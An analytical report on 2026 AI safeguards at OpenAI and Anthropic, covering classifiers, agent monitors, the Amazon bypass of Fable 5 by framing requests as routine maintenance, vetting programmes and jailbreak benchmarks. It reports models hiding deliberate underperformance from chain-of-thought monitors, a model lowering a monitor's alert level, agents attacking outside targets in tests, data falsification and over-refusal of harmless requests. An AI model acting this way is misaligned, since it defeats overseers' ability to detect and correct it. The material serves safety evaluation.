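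The safeguards hinder biologists less. On harmless biology prompts, unnecessary refusals rose from 1.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.2% with Astra. SecureBio tested a version with safeguards switched on and found a larger change. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2%, but also refused 4.7% of harmless ones, up from 1%. The stronger safeguards thus roughly halved the share of requests that wrongly got through, to 17.1%, but raised the share of wrong refusals almost fivefold. That 17.1% doesn't consist entirely of serious failures, because SecureBio draws its own line between acceptable and unacceptable requests, and it noted in its earlier test of GPT-5.6 Sol that the answers that get through vary a great deal in risk.

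### Stopping an agent that exceeds its instructions

Misuse filters are designed to stop users from causing harm. But Astra can also work for hours with software tools, and may do something harmful that nobody asked for. OpenAI had seen this in the Hugging Face incident, when its agents, which did not include Astra, broke into another company's systems while taking a cyber test. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in.

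For Astra, another monitor reads the agent's actions together with its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. The monitor looks for signs that the agent is exceeding the user's instructions, for example by moving private data or deleting files without permission. If it finds a serious problem, it can pause or end the task. Users of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, may be able to review what happened and let the agent continue, but tasks run through the API, the interface for developers, stop.

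The monitor runs alongside the agent and does not approve each action in advance, so harm can occur before it intervenes. Some API requests also carry no lasting conversation identifier, so the monitor can raise an alert about them but cannot link them together or pause the task. OpenAI does not run the monitor on its older Chat Completions interface, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time.

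The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult simulated cyber tests in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, the model attacked outside targets, for example by trying to insert malicious code into open-source software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra sometimes suspected that the environment was simulated, so the institute could not tell how often it would behave this way in reality.

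Reading the chain of thought may also become less useful. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When researchers told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that they were doing so, a monitor given only the reasoning caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. The first layer of the production monitor, which is also given the actions, caught almost none from either model. Conspicuous attacks are easier to catch than quiet underperformance. A monitor with the full record caught every case in which Astra, on instruction, broke into a decoy system, because the break-in was visible in its actions.

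### Why OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient

OpenAI's policy requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI argued that Astra's safeguards do this for harm caused by malicious users and by the model's own unauthorised actions. It relies on refusals, monitors, account enforcement and restricted access to counter malicious users. To prevent unauthorised actions, it relies mainly on training the model to stay within its instructions, with the agent monitor as a second defence.

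Like Anthropic, OpenAI tolerates occasional safeguard failures in biology because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help. This argument applies only partly to software, because an attacker can copy a working attack and use it without the model. One of OpenAI's own disaster scenarios is an attack that spreads by itself through widely used systems. Developing such an attack still takes time, and the 29-hour browser run would have given the monitors many chances to flag it.

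Four private firms tried to break the safeguards before release, and they had more information than ordinary users get about which layer had blocked them. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which were that it had to unlock prohibited help and leave the model's capabilities usable. OpenAI does not name the firms or say how many hours they spent, so their lack of success is hard to interpret. OpenAI's internal team, which had access to the model's reasoning and the internal policies, did find new jailbreaks.

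There is less outside evidence about the model's own behaviour. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test Astra. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs of one simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra showed awareness of being tested in about half of Apollo's samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

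OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considered an internal report on this and made a recommendation, and the company's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. The public summary leaves out details that could help attackers, and neither it nor the policy gives an acceptable failure rate. The tests are good evidence that Astra is better protected than GPT-5.6 Sol, but they don't settle whether it is protected enough for its greater ability, which is the policy's standard. Only 27 days passed between the first warning that Astra might be Critical and the start of its release.

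### Changes after the release

On September 9, OpenAI revised its account of Astra's alignment tests to stress that the absence of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings. On September 22, it published results for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it rates High but not Critical in cybersecurity. Both have the GPT-5.6 generation's safeguards. GPT-6 Sol refuses fewer cyber jailbreaks than Astra, but it is also much less dangerous. Its success rate on the newer set of software flaws was 5.5%, compared with 31.5% for Astra. In one sabotage test, GPT-6 Sol had some success at keeping OpenAI's production monitor from assigning its actions the priority level that alerts the security team.

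A week later OpenAI launched dots, agents that run continuously on Astra, each with its own cloud computer and browser. They read incoming mail and act on it, so OpenAI sent them 16,600 malicious emails among 33,400 harmless ones. None of the attacks succeeded. The agents had more trouble keeping track of permissions over a long series of tasks. They moderately exceeded their instructions in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. OpenAI observed no severe violations in that test.

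## Claude Fable 5: a release that depended on its classifiers

Anthropic released a single model in two forms on June 9, 2026, about three months before OpenAI began releasing Astra. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public behind broad classifiers. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to vetted partners, mostly security teams and companies that run important infrastructure.

Until then, Anthropic had kept models of this class from the public. In April it had given their predecessor, Mythos Preview, only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing flaws in critical software. Anthropic rates Mythos 5 above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting such flaws, and its tests also showed a growing ability to do real biological research. Anthropic had said it hoped to offer these abilities to all users once its safeguards could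 reliably prevent misuse. The public release therefore depended on the classifiers, because if they failed, any user could get abilities that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release to the public two months earlier.

### A weaker model for flagged requests

The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, answered it instead and the user saw a notice. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 as Its First Public Mythos-Class Model*, some of the safeguards against distillation were invisible at first. Developers objected, and Anthropic admitted it had made the wrong tradeoff and switched to a visible fallback. When a safeguard is invisible, an honest customer can't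 tell whether the model or the safeguard caused a poor answer.

Anthropic also gave Fable 5 a larger safety margin than any of its earlier models. It set the classifiers to flag many requests that it knew were probably harmless, so Fable 5 answered only requests that looked very clearly safe.

Fallback makes a wide margin more affordable. Write $p$ for the chance that a request is harmful, $B$ for the cost of blocking a harmless request, and $H$ for the cost of answering a harmful one. Blocking has the lower expected cost when $pH > (1-p)B$, which means

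$$p > \frac{B}{B+H}$$

If $H$ is 1,000 times $B$, the developer should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. If an answer from the weaker model makes a wrong block only a fifth as bad, the cut-off falls to about 0.02%. (These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the weaker model's answers do no serious harm.) Wrong blocks also affect some users more than others. Someone repairing a web page may hardly notice the switch to Opus 4.8, while a biologist loses the abilities that made the new model worth using.

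Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. This is an average across all users, so a virologist could still trigger a fallback in nearly every session.

Red-teaming results were fairly good for a new system. An external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. In one outside partner's tests, Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, with or without any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. Public techniques are an easy test, however, because a developer can train against them. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first test. Anthropic said at launch that it probably could not rule out such jailbreaks, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could detect them before anyone used them on a large scale.

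To help with that detection, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. The stored exchanges also help staff find false positives.

### Four categories of cyber use

After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published a detailed list of what its cyber classifiers should block and allow. The list gave users an unusually clear view of these rules, which developers' policies usually leave to staff.

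| Category | Example request | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Write software that encrypts a company's files for ransom | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Break into a client's network to test its defences | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | List the services running on an organisation's public servers | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
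| Benign use | Explain what a set of firewall logs shows | Allow; any block is a false positive |

Anthropic prohibits uses that help attackers far more than defenders, although defenders need some of them. High-risk dual use covers the daily work of penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems and report how they did it. Anthropic says legitimate and harmful cases differ in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". A classifier that reads only the conversation cannot establish either, because a thief can claim to have a contract and a real tester may not mention one.

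Anthropic wanted to block Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models could not easily find, and to let it find the rest. This goal makes sense because hiding a flaw that attackers can find with another model only hinders defenders. But a user's request to review a program does not show whether the program contains an easy flaw, a hard one or none. The classifier could screen the answer instead, but that would require an estimate of how well rival models would have done, which would go out of date whenever a competitor released a better model.

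Epoch AI, a research institute, distinguishes finding a flaw from exploit development, which means working out how to use a known flaw to make a system misbehave. An attacker needs to do both. Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview to be a major advance in exploit development, which supports Anthropic's decision to block automatic exploit generation more strictly than the search for flaws.

### The Amazon report and the suspension

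Fable 5 had been available for two days when the dispute began. Amazon researchers had found they could get the model to identify software flaws by presenting the work as routine maintenance.

Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials on the evening of Thursday, June 11. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at Anthropic, the government then called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. The models stayed up, and at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export control directive. Users lost access by about 10 p.m.

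The directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including American citizens and the partners it had vetted for Mythos 5. Its other models stayed available. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the cyber and technology sectors.

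Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argued that a narrow potential jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a commercial model. Applying this standard across the industry, it said, would essentially halt all new releases, because every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses. However, an administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

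Anthropic was therefore judging Fable 5 by what a user could get past its filters, while the official was judging it by what the underlying model could do. The official's approach is reasonable if a small weakness could later turn out to be a large one. But it makes safeguards almost irrelevant to the decision, which gives developers less reason to build good filters.

A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that the order would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. Anthropic said that the government had given only verbal evidence and that the letter did not explain the concern in detail. Both accounts could be true if officials found the company dismissive but gave it too little information to act on.

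### Could weaker models do the same?

Anthropic's main technical defence was that the bypass had revealed nothing new. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5.

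This is strong evidence that the answers Amazon obtained did little harm, but weaker evidence about the risk of the technique itself. Many models can find these flaws, so the results don't show whether Fable 5 would use its greater ability in response to the same kind of request. A better test would apply the technique to programs whose flaws only a Mythos-class model can find, and check whether the other safeguards stop it. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the results it gives are for the flaws in Amazon's report.

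Anthropic's description of the bypass as minor is also a little generous. On June 12, the company mentioned only a small number of known, simple flaws. On June 30, it added the exploit demonstration but still placed the finding within the safety margin and called it routine defensive work. Yet Anthropic classifies exploit development as high-risk dual use, which Fable 5 was supposed to block. The demonstration may have been harmless in practice, but it arguably violated the company's own restrictions.

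Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security and a former government adviser, reviewed the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the researchers had found flaws by asking the questions ordinary defenders would ask. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a blog post in which she argued that the weakness "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying would only make the model worse for defence. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so a filter that stops it from finding flaws also tends to stop it from repairing them.

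Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to rescind the controls, and about 100 security professionals signed it. The signatories argued that Mythos-class models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that defenders were losing a tool while Chinese models improved quickly. This goes further than Anthropic's account, since Anthropic also says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws more effectively than any other model. If Anthropic is right, the letter makes a good case that this bypass did little damage, but a weaker case that a more serious bypass would not matter.

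Politics may also have affected the decision. Kahn notes Axios' report that one official called Moussouris a "radical Democrat", and that Anthropic's choice of her as a reviewer may have increased the tension.

### The retrained classifier and the return

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the company says, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The figure does not measure how well the classifier handles other techniques, and Anthropic does not say how many variations of this one it tested.

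The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, roughly as Moussouris had predicted. Developers can train a filter to block almost any behaviour they can describe, but in this case some of that behaviour was ordinary repair work.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* also attributes this verdict to Anthropic, so both accounts of CAISI's view come from the company under review. If the report is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly even of the safeguards in place when the government restricted the model. It is therefore unclear from the verdict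 what the new classifier had to achieve before the model could return.

In a statement quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". He mentioned agreement across the government and American leadership in AI, but did not name a standard either. Someone familiar with the matter had already described the arrangement to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime". Anthropic says it supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but wants a statutory process based on technical facts.

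On June 26 the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 it lifted the export controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a fragile truce. Anthropic promised to give government partners expanded early access to powerful models and their safeguards, notify them of significant jailbreaks, and share any new safeguards for independent testing. It also began work with Amazon and other companies on a common scale for rating jailbreaks.

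### Biology behind a broad filter

Anthropic set the widest safety margin in biology. It had long blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it no longer trusted that approach for Mythos-class models. It worried about well-funded attackers who could disguise dangerous work as ordinary research, and its tests had shown how useful the model could be to them.

In one test, models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics supplied unpublished variants of the virus, a type that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models without any explicit training for the task. Anthropic thought this skill could advance gene therapy, but that someone could also use it to design a dangerous virus.

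Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. The block was meant to catch questions about pathogens, but it also applied to harmless ones, so a patient who asked about a blood test could get an answer from Opus 4.8 instead. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that AI researchers reacted angrily when they learned of the rerouting. Anthropic had advertised the model's scientific abilities at the same launch, which probably made the reaction worse.

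Anthropic defended the broad filter by saying that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months for everyone, including the many users who never ask about biology.

Anthropic released the more precise classifier on August 7. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company consulted internal and external experts, rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could now answer questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, and give healthcare professionals more help with clinical tasks.

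The 85% reduction in fallbacks doesn't show how much access biologists regained. If patients and students had triggered 85 of every 100 fallbacks and researchers the other 15, an update that removed only the first 85 would produce the reported reduction without helping any researchers. The truth may be close to that, because Anthropic still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, and says that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

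Anthropic also checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. It published no miss rate for either version, so the effect of the change on security is unknown. Any loss may be small, because the update mainly allowed subjects far from weapons work, and training data about allowed content had made the first Constitutional Classifiers more robust.

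The fallback for biology also changed, from Opus 4.8 to the newer Opus 5. Flagged users therefore got better answers than in June, although Anthropic says Opus 5 is less capable in biology than Fable 5. Anthropic has to check this again whenever it upgrades the fallback model, because the fallback protects against misuse only while that model is much less dangerous than Fable 5.

### Moving the line for cybersecurity

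Anthropic soon relaxed its cyber rules too. SecurityWeek reports that the company made the classifiers on Opus 5, released in July, less restrictive than Fable 5's and expected them to intervene about 85% less often. They allowed Opus 5 to search source code for flaws but blocked penetration testing, exploit generation and searches of binary code, the compiled form in which companies usually distribute software.

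On September 1 Anthropic applied much the same division to Fable 5's successor. According to its *Made with Fable 5.1*, users could now use the model to find software flaws, but requests for penetration tests, exploits and binary scans still went to an Opus model. Anthropic expected about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool.

Anthropic also describes this change as 60% fewer false positives, but part of the drop came from new rules. Blocking a search for hard-to-find flaws was correct under the July policy but would apparently be a false positive under the September one. The number of blocks could therefore fall even if the classifier became no better at telling attackers from defenders.

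The new rule is close to what Moussouris had argued for in June. It arrived with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic says had the best cyber abilities of any model it had released. The company evidently decided that defenders gain more than attackers when anyone can use the model to find flaws. In July it had argued that the security community had long held this view, at least when the people who find flaws disclose them responsibly. Attackers will not disclose the flaws they find, so the block on exploits is the main obstacle left to them.

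Comparing the two forms of the model also gives an estimate of how much the safeguards reduce performance on ordinary work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Both are the same model, and Fable 5.1 lost points partly because a weaker model completed the tasks that its classifiers interrupted. The loss varies with the subject. On a test of scientific research, the later Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%.

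In September, Anthropic weakened another layer by letting eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with no data retention. The exemption would last until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards was ready, a system that would store exchanges on the customer's own infrastructure and run automated monitoring there. In June, Anthropic had defended its 30-day retention rule as a way to research and fix jailbreaks, even though the rule hurt its relations with customers. The exemption makes a stolen account at an eligible business harder to investigate, although the businesses themselves may be unlikely attackers.

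### Checking who is asking

Better classifiers cannot resolve every dual-use request, because an attacker and a defender may send identical text. Information about the sender can help a filter distinguish between them.

Suppose that 100 people ask for a working exploit and one of them is an attacker. A vetting programme admits 90% of the defenders and 1% of the attackers. The share of attackers in each group is then

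$$\text{vetted: } \frac{0.01}{0.01 + 89.1} \approx 0.011\%, \qquad \text{everyone else: } \frac{0.99}{0.99 + 9.9} \approx 9.1\%$$

With the earlier 0.02% cut-off, the developer should answer the vetted users and block the others. These numbers are also invented, but they show how much depends on the quality of the vetting. If the programme admitted 20% of attackers, they would make up about 0.2% of vetted users, ten times the cut-off. The programme also raises the share of attackers among the remaining users from 1% to 9%. This strengthens the case for applying a strict filter to that group, which includes defenders who did not apply or were wrongly rejected.

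Anthropic first planned to offer a small number of researchers Fable 5 with its biology and chemistry safeguards removed. By August 27 it had enrolled the first participants in an access programme it was developing with the US government, now called the Life Sciences Verification Program. Approved professionals can use Mythos models with safeguards that allow more life sciences research and development, while all other safeguards, such as those against developing cyberattacks, stay in place. The programme also loosens the biology safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models, which matters to laboratories that do not need the most expensive model.

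Anthropic has also expanded access for security work. In August, its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that business customers could run the model through Claude Security, a product that scans code and suggests fixes. These customers get some of the model's ability but cannot direct it freely. On October 6, Anthropic divided its programme for security professionals into three tiers, described in its *Cyber Verification Program*.

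| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Applicants | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
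| Main checks | Identity or business registration, description of the work | Evidence of professional testing, background checks | In-depth review with the US government |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

The members of Project Glasswing move to Specialized Access, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). In every tier, Anthropic still prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. This list is much shorter than the prohibited category for Fable 5. Approved teams can now do some work that the July rules prohibited for all Fable users, such as developing offensive tools. The four categories therefore describe what Anthropic allows users without special approval to do, and the limits differ by tier.

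Vetting gives better evidence about identity than about intent. An individual can qualify for Defense Access with a government photo ID, possibly a live selfie, and a description of the work. These checks should deter people who fear exposure, but they cannot show what someone will do after approval. Red Team Access requires more, such as professional accreditation or a redacted report from an earlier test. Anthropic enforces some security rules in software, such as limits on how long an access key works, but it largely relies on the applicant's word that other rules are followed, such as background checks on staff.

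On a Team plan, approval applies to every user in the organisation, including people Anthropic has not examined individually. A security firm that wants to serve its own customers needs separate approval, and Anthropic does not yet accept products in which customers can prompt the model directly. Without these limits, one approved firm could pass its looser safeguards on to thousands of unvetted customers.

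Intermediaries and false identities are a practical problem. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes users who hid their location and the purpose of their work. Individual biology requests can look legitimate, so Anthropic had to identify these users from a wider pattern of use, which is a good reason to keep monitoring accounts after approval. Anthropic requires data retention in the Cyber Verification Program for this purpose, but exempts organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos, as long as they use the models only internally. Anthropic may therefore have the fewest records on some of the users with the loosest filters.

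Access rules based on identity can also exclude legitimate users. In September, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations while it discussed wider access with the government. This restriction may reduce the risk of espionage, but a hospital security team in another country could have the same need and skill as an American one and still get the weaker model for a penetration test.

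Anthropic has kept this arrangement in its newest models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 as one underlying model, with the Mythos version available only through the two verification programmes.

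## Independent tests of safeguards and ratings of bypasses

Most of the evidence about Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters comes from tests that the companies ran, paid for or reported themselves. Each company chose its own questions and pass mark, so the results are of little use for judging whose filter is stronger. Outside groups now run the same tests on several companies' models, and developers have begun to agree on how to rate the weaknesses that testers find.

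### What a sound test needs

A tester first needs requests that a safeguard should block. Some requests are harmful only because the user states a bad purpose. An attacker can leave the purpose out and ask for the same facts, so a refusal of the original wording proves little. Better test requests are for something that has almost no legitimate use, however the user phrases the request.

Testers also have to adapt when a model refuses. A fixed list of attacks doesn't allow this, though it is easy to repeat on every new model. Tests by skilled people who keep changing their approach are more realistic, but the results depend on the testers' skill and are hard to repeat. A good report therefore includes the hours, queries or money each success took and what the testers knew about the defences.

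Graders have to assess how useful an answer is as well as whether the model refused. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test built on biological research questions, argues that refusal rates alone rank models incorrectly. It includes 15 prompts that every model should refuse at least 95% of the time, which means refusing all 15. However, its software looks for stock phrases in the first 600 characters of an answer, so it can mistake an apology followed by help for a refusal.

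Finally, a test needs harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of 500 harmful prompts with a harmless one on the same subject. In one pair, about a 1950 robbery in Boston, the harmful prompt asks for a modernised version in which the thieves defeat present-day security systems, while the harmless one asks only for an account of the event.

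Experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions for each harmful prompt, asking whether the response contains particular kinds of useful help. Three language models answer each question, and the majority decides. If the majority answer is yes for two questions out of five, the response scores 40. A model's risk score is its average over all harmful prompts, and its over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless prompts it refuses. Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard gives results for both the published prompts and a private set.

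| Model | Risk score | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.0 | 21.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | 16.0 | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 4, with reasoning | 24.8 | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 version | 61.7 | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.4 | 0.5% |

These models are old, but the table shows why the second column matters. The leaderboard uses only the risk score, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks above o3 even though it refused nearly three times as many harmless prompts. The risk score also doesn't show how harm is distributed. A score of 25 could mean that every answer contained a quarter of the dangerous details, or that a quarter of the answers contained all of them, and the second case is much worse.

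FORTRESS leaves out cyberattacks because the researchers found the risk too hard to grade automatically. Human testers wrote its harmful prompts, each a single message, while trying them on models available in March and April 2025, so a good score today shows resistance to old attacks. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) extends the method to test whether safeguards still work when the language and geopolitical setting change, for instance by replacing an American test site with a South Korean one.

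### Hours to a universal jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute tests safeguards with human experts who adapt their attacks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on two years of this work, Xander Davies defines a universal jailbreak as one that gets a user through a harmful process requiring many exchanges with the model, not just a single offensive answer. His team broke the safeguards of every frontier model it tested, but this became much harder as developers put more engineering into the safeguards. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive model generations.

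That is real progress, and the rise in hours may understate how much harder the task has become for a newcomer. The institute's testers gain experience with each model, so they would probably bypass an unchanged filter faster the second time. Developers also give them information that outsiders lack.

The results for OpenAI's models are the most detailed. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including tasks where the model acts as an agent over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

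The institute tested the next generation's safeguards in rounds, and OpenAI made repairs between them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated July 9, says the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some let the model complete long tasks in finding and exploiting software flaws, apparently without reducing its abilities. The testers could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

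The best jailbreak OpenAI found in its own search barely reduced the model's cyber skills. With blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a public test of those skills, when jailbroken and 83.6% when not. In cybersecurity, this result gives little support to the argument, sometimes made by developers, that jailbreaks are tolerable because they make the model less capable. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model initially solved 10% of the tasks, and after repairs it solved none.

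### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

The broadest public comparison of safeguards comes from FAR.AI, the nonprofit that found a universal jailbreak for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) tested the leading models of four companies against the same 1,500 attacks in June and July 2026.

The test used 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources. These include ways to frame a request, ways to disguise text, and fixed follow-up messages. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. Software drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand. None of the attacks changed in response to what the model did, which made the test easy to repeat but left out the strongest methods.

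The test has 360 harmful requests, with 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half are for specific technical content, with no stated motive, and the other half are less technical but plainly malicious. Two specialists reviewed each technical request to check that it made scientific sense and that no harmless rewording would preserve its content. They agreed less often about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous procedures overlap with industrial ones.

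Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers used three stages. An attack had to succeed on at least four of eight requests in a field, then on at least half of 24 new ones, and finally on at least 75% of all 72. An attack that passed the last stage in at least one field counted as a universal jailbreak. The early stages probably discarded few good attacks. For example, an attack that works 75% of the time would pass the first stage about 97% of the time.

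| Model | Found among 1,000 random attacks | Found among 500 expert attacks | Total | Estimated cost per find, random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

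The gap between the two pairs is too large for chance or grading errors to explain. More than three-quarters of the expert's attacks worked on Grok 4.5, and nearly half on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also yielded no universal jailbreaks. The Opus 4.8 result is useful because Anthropic was sending Fable 5's blocked requests to that model.

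However, many of the 448 attacks on Grok share components, so they don't represent 448 separate weaknesses, and one good fix might block dozens of them. The expert's attacks also worked best in the same fields as the random ones, which suggests that the expert was exploiting the same weaknesses more efficiently.

The costs assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for ranking models than for predicting what a criminal would spend. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, says that $58 bought an attack on Grok that worked "across every domain we tested". The technical report doesn't support this. In the report, $58 is the average cost of an attack that is universal in at least one field, and most of the attacks found at random worked in only one. In cybersecurity alone, the figure for Grok was $24.

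FAR.AI's grader probably made the test stricter than it looks. Another language model judged whether each answer complied, stayed on the subject and contained at least half of the expected harmful details. Compared with human labels on 600 answers, it wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. If those rates applied evenly, an attack with a true success rate $s$ would get a measured rate of

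$$m = 0.764\,s + 0.023\,(1-s)$$

and would need $s \approx 98\%$ to reach the 75% mark. In biology the grader missed about a third of real successes, so on the same assumption even a perfect attack would score about 67% and fail. The errors cannot be that even, because ten attacks passed in biology on the older Grok 4.3. But the expert search found none in biology on Grok 4.5, and a grader this strict makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement is real.

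The comparison also has no matched harmless requests, which matters most for Claude Fable 5. FAR.AI tested it in the week of July 13, when Anthropic was still blocking almost all biology questions, and a model that answers almost nothing about biology will resist biological jailbreaks. OpenAI also said that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards blocked about ten times more potentially harmful activity than before and could cause friction for harmless users. The two leaders may have the best filters, but the test cannot distinguish filters that accurately target harmful requests from filters that also block many harmless ones.

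FAR.AI is not fully independent of the companies it ranks, because it tests unreleased models for many frontier developers. Developers that have worked with it may already have fixed some of the weaknesses its attacks exploit. These fixes would improve security, but they could also make those developers' filters look stronger against unfamiliar attackers than they are.

### A minimum standard

FAR.AI built its Minimal Standard for Safeguards from the same set of attacks. A model meets the standard if no known or easily found version of the attacks can reliably get it to give usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI argues that any frontier developer can meet the standard with defences that others have described publicly and already use. It recommends monitoring the model's reasoning and activations, filtering inputs and outputs separately, training the model to put the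 developer's instructions above the user's, and testing combinations of attacks.

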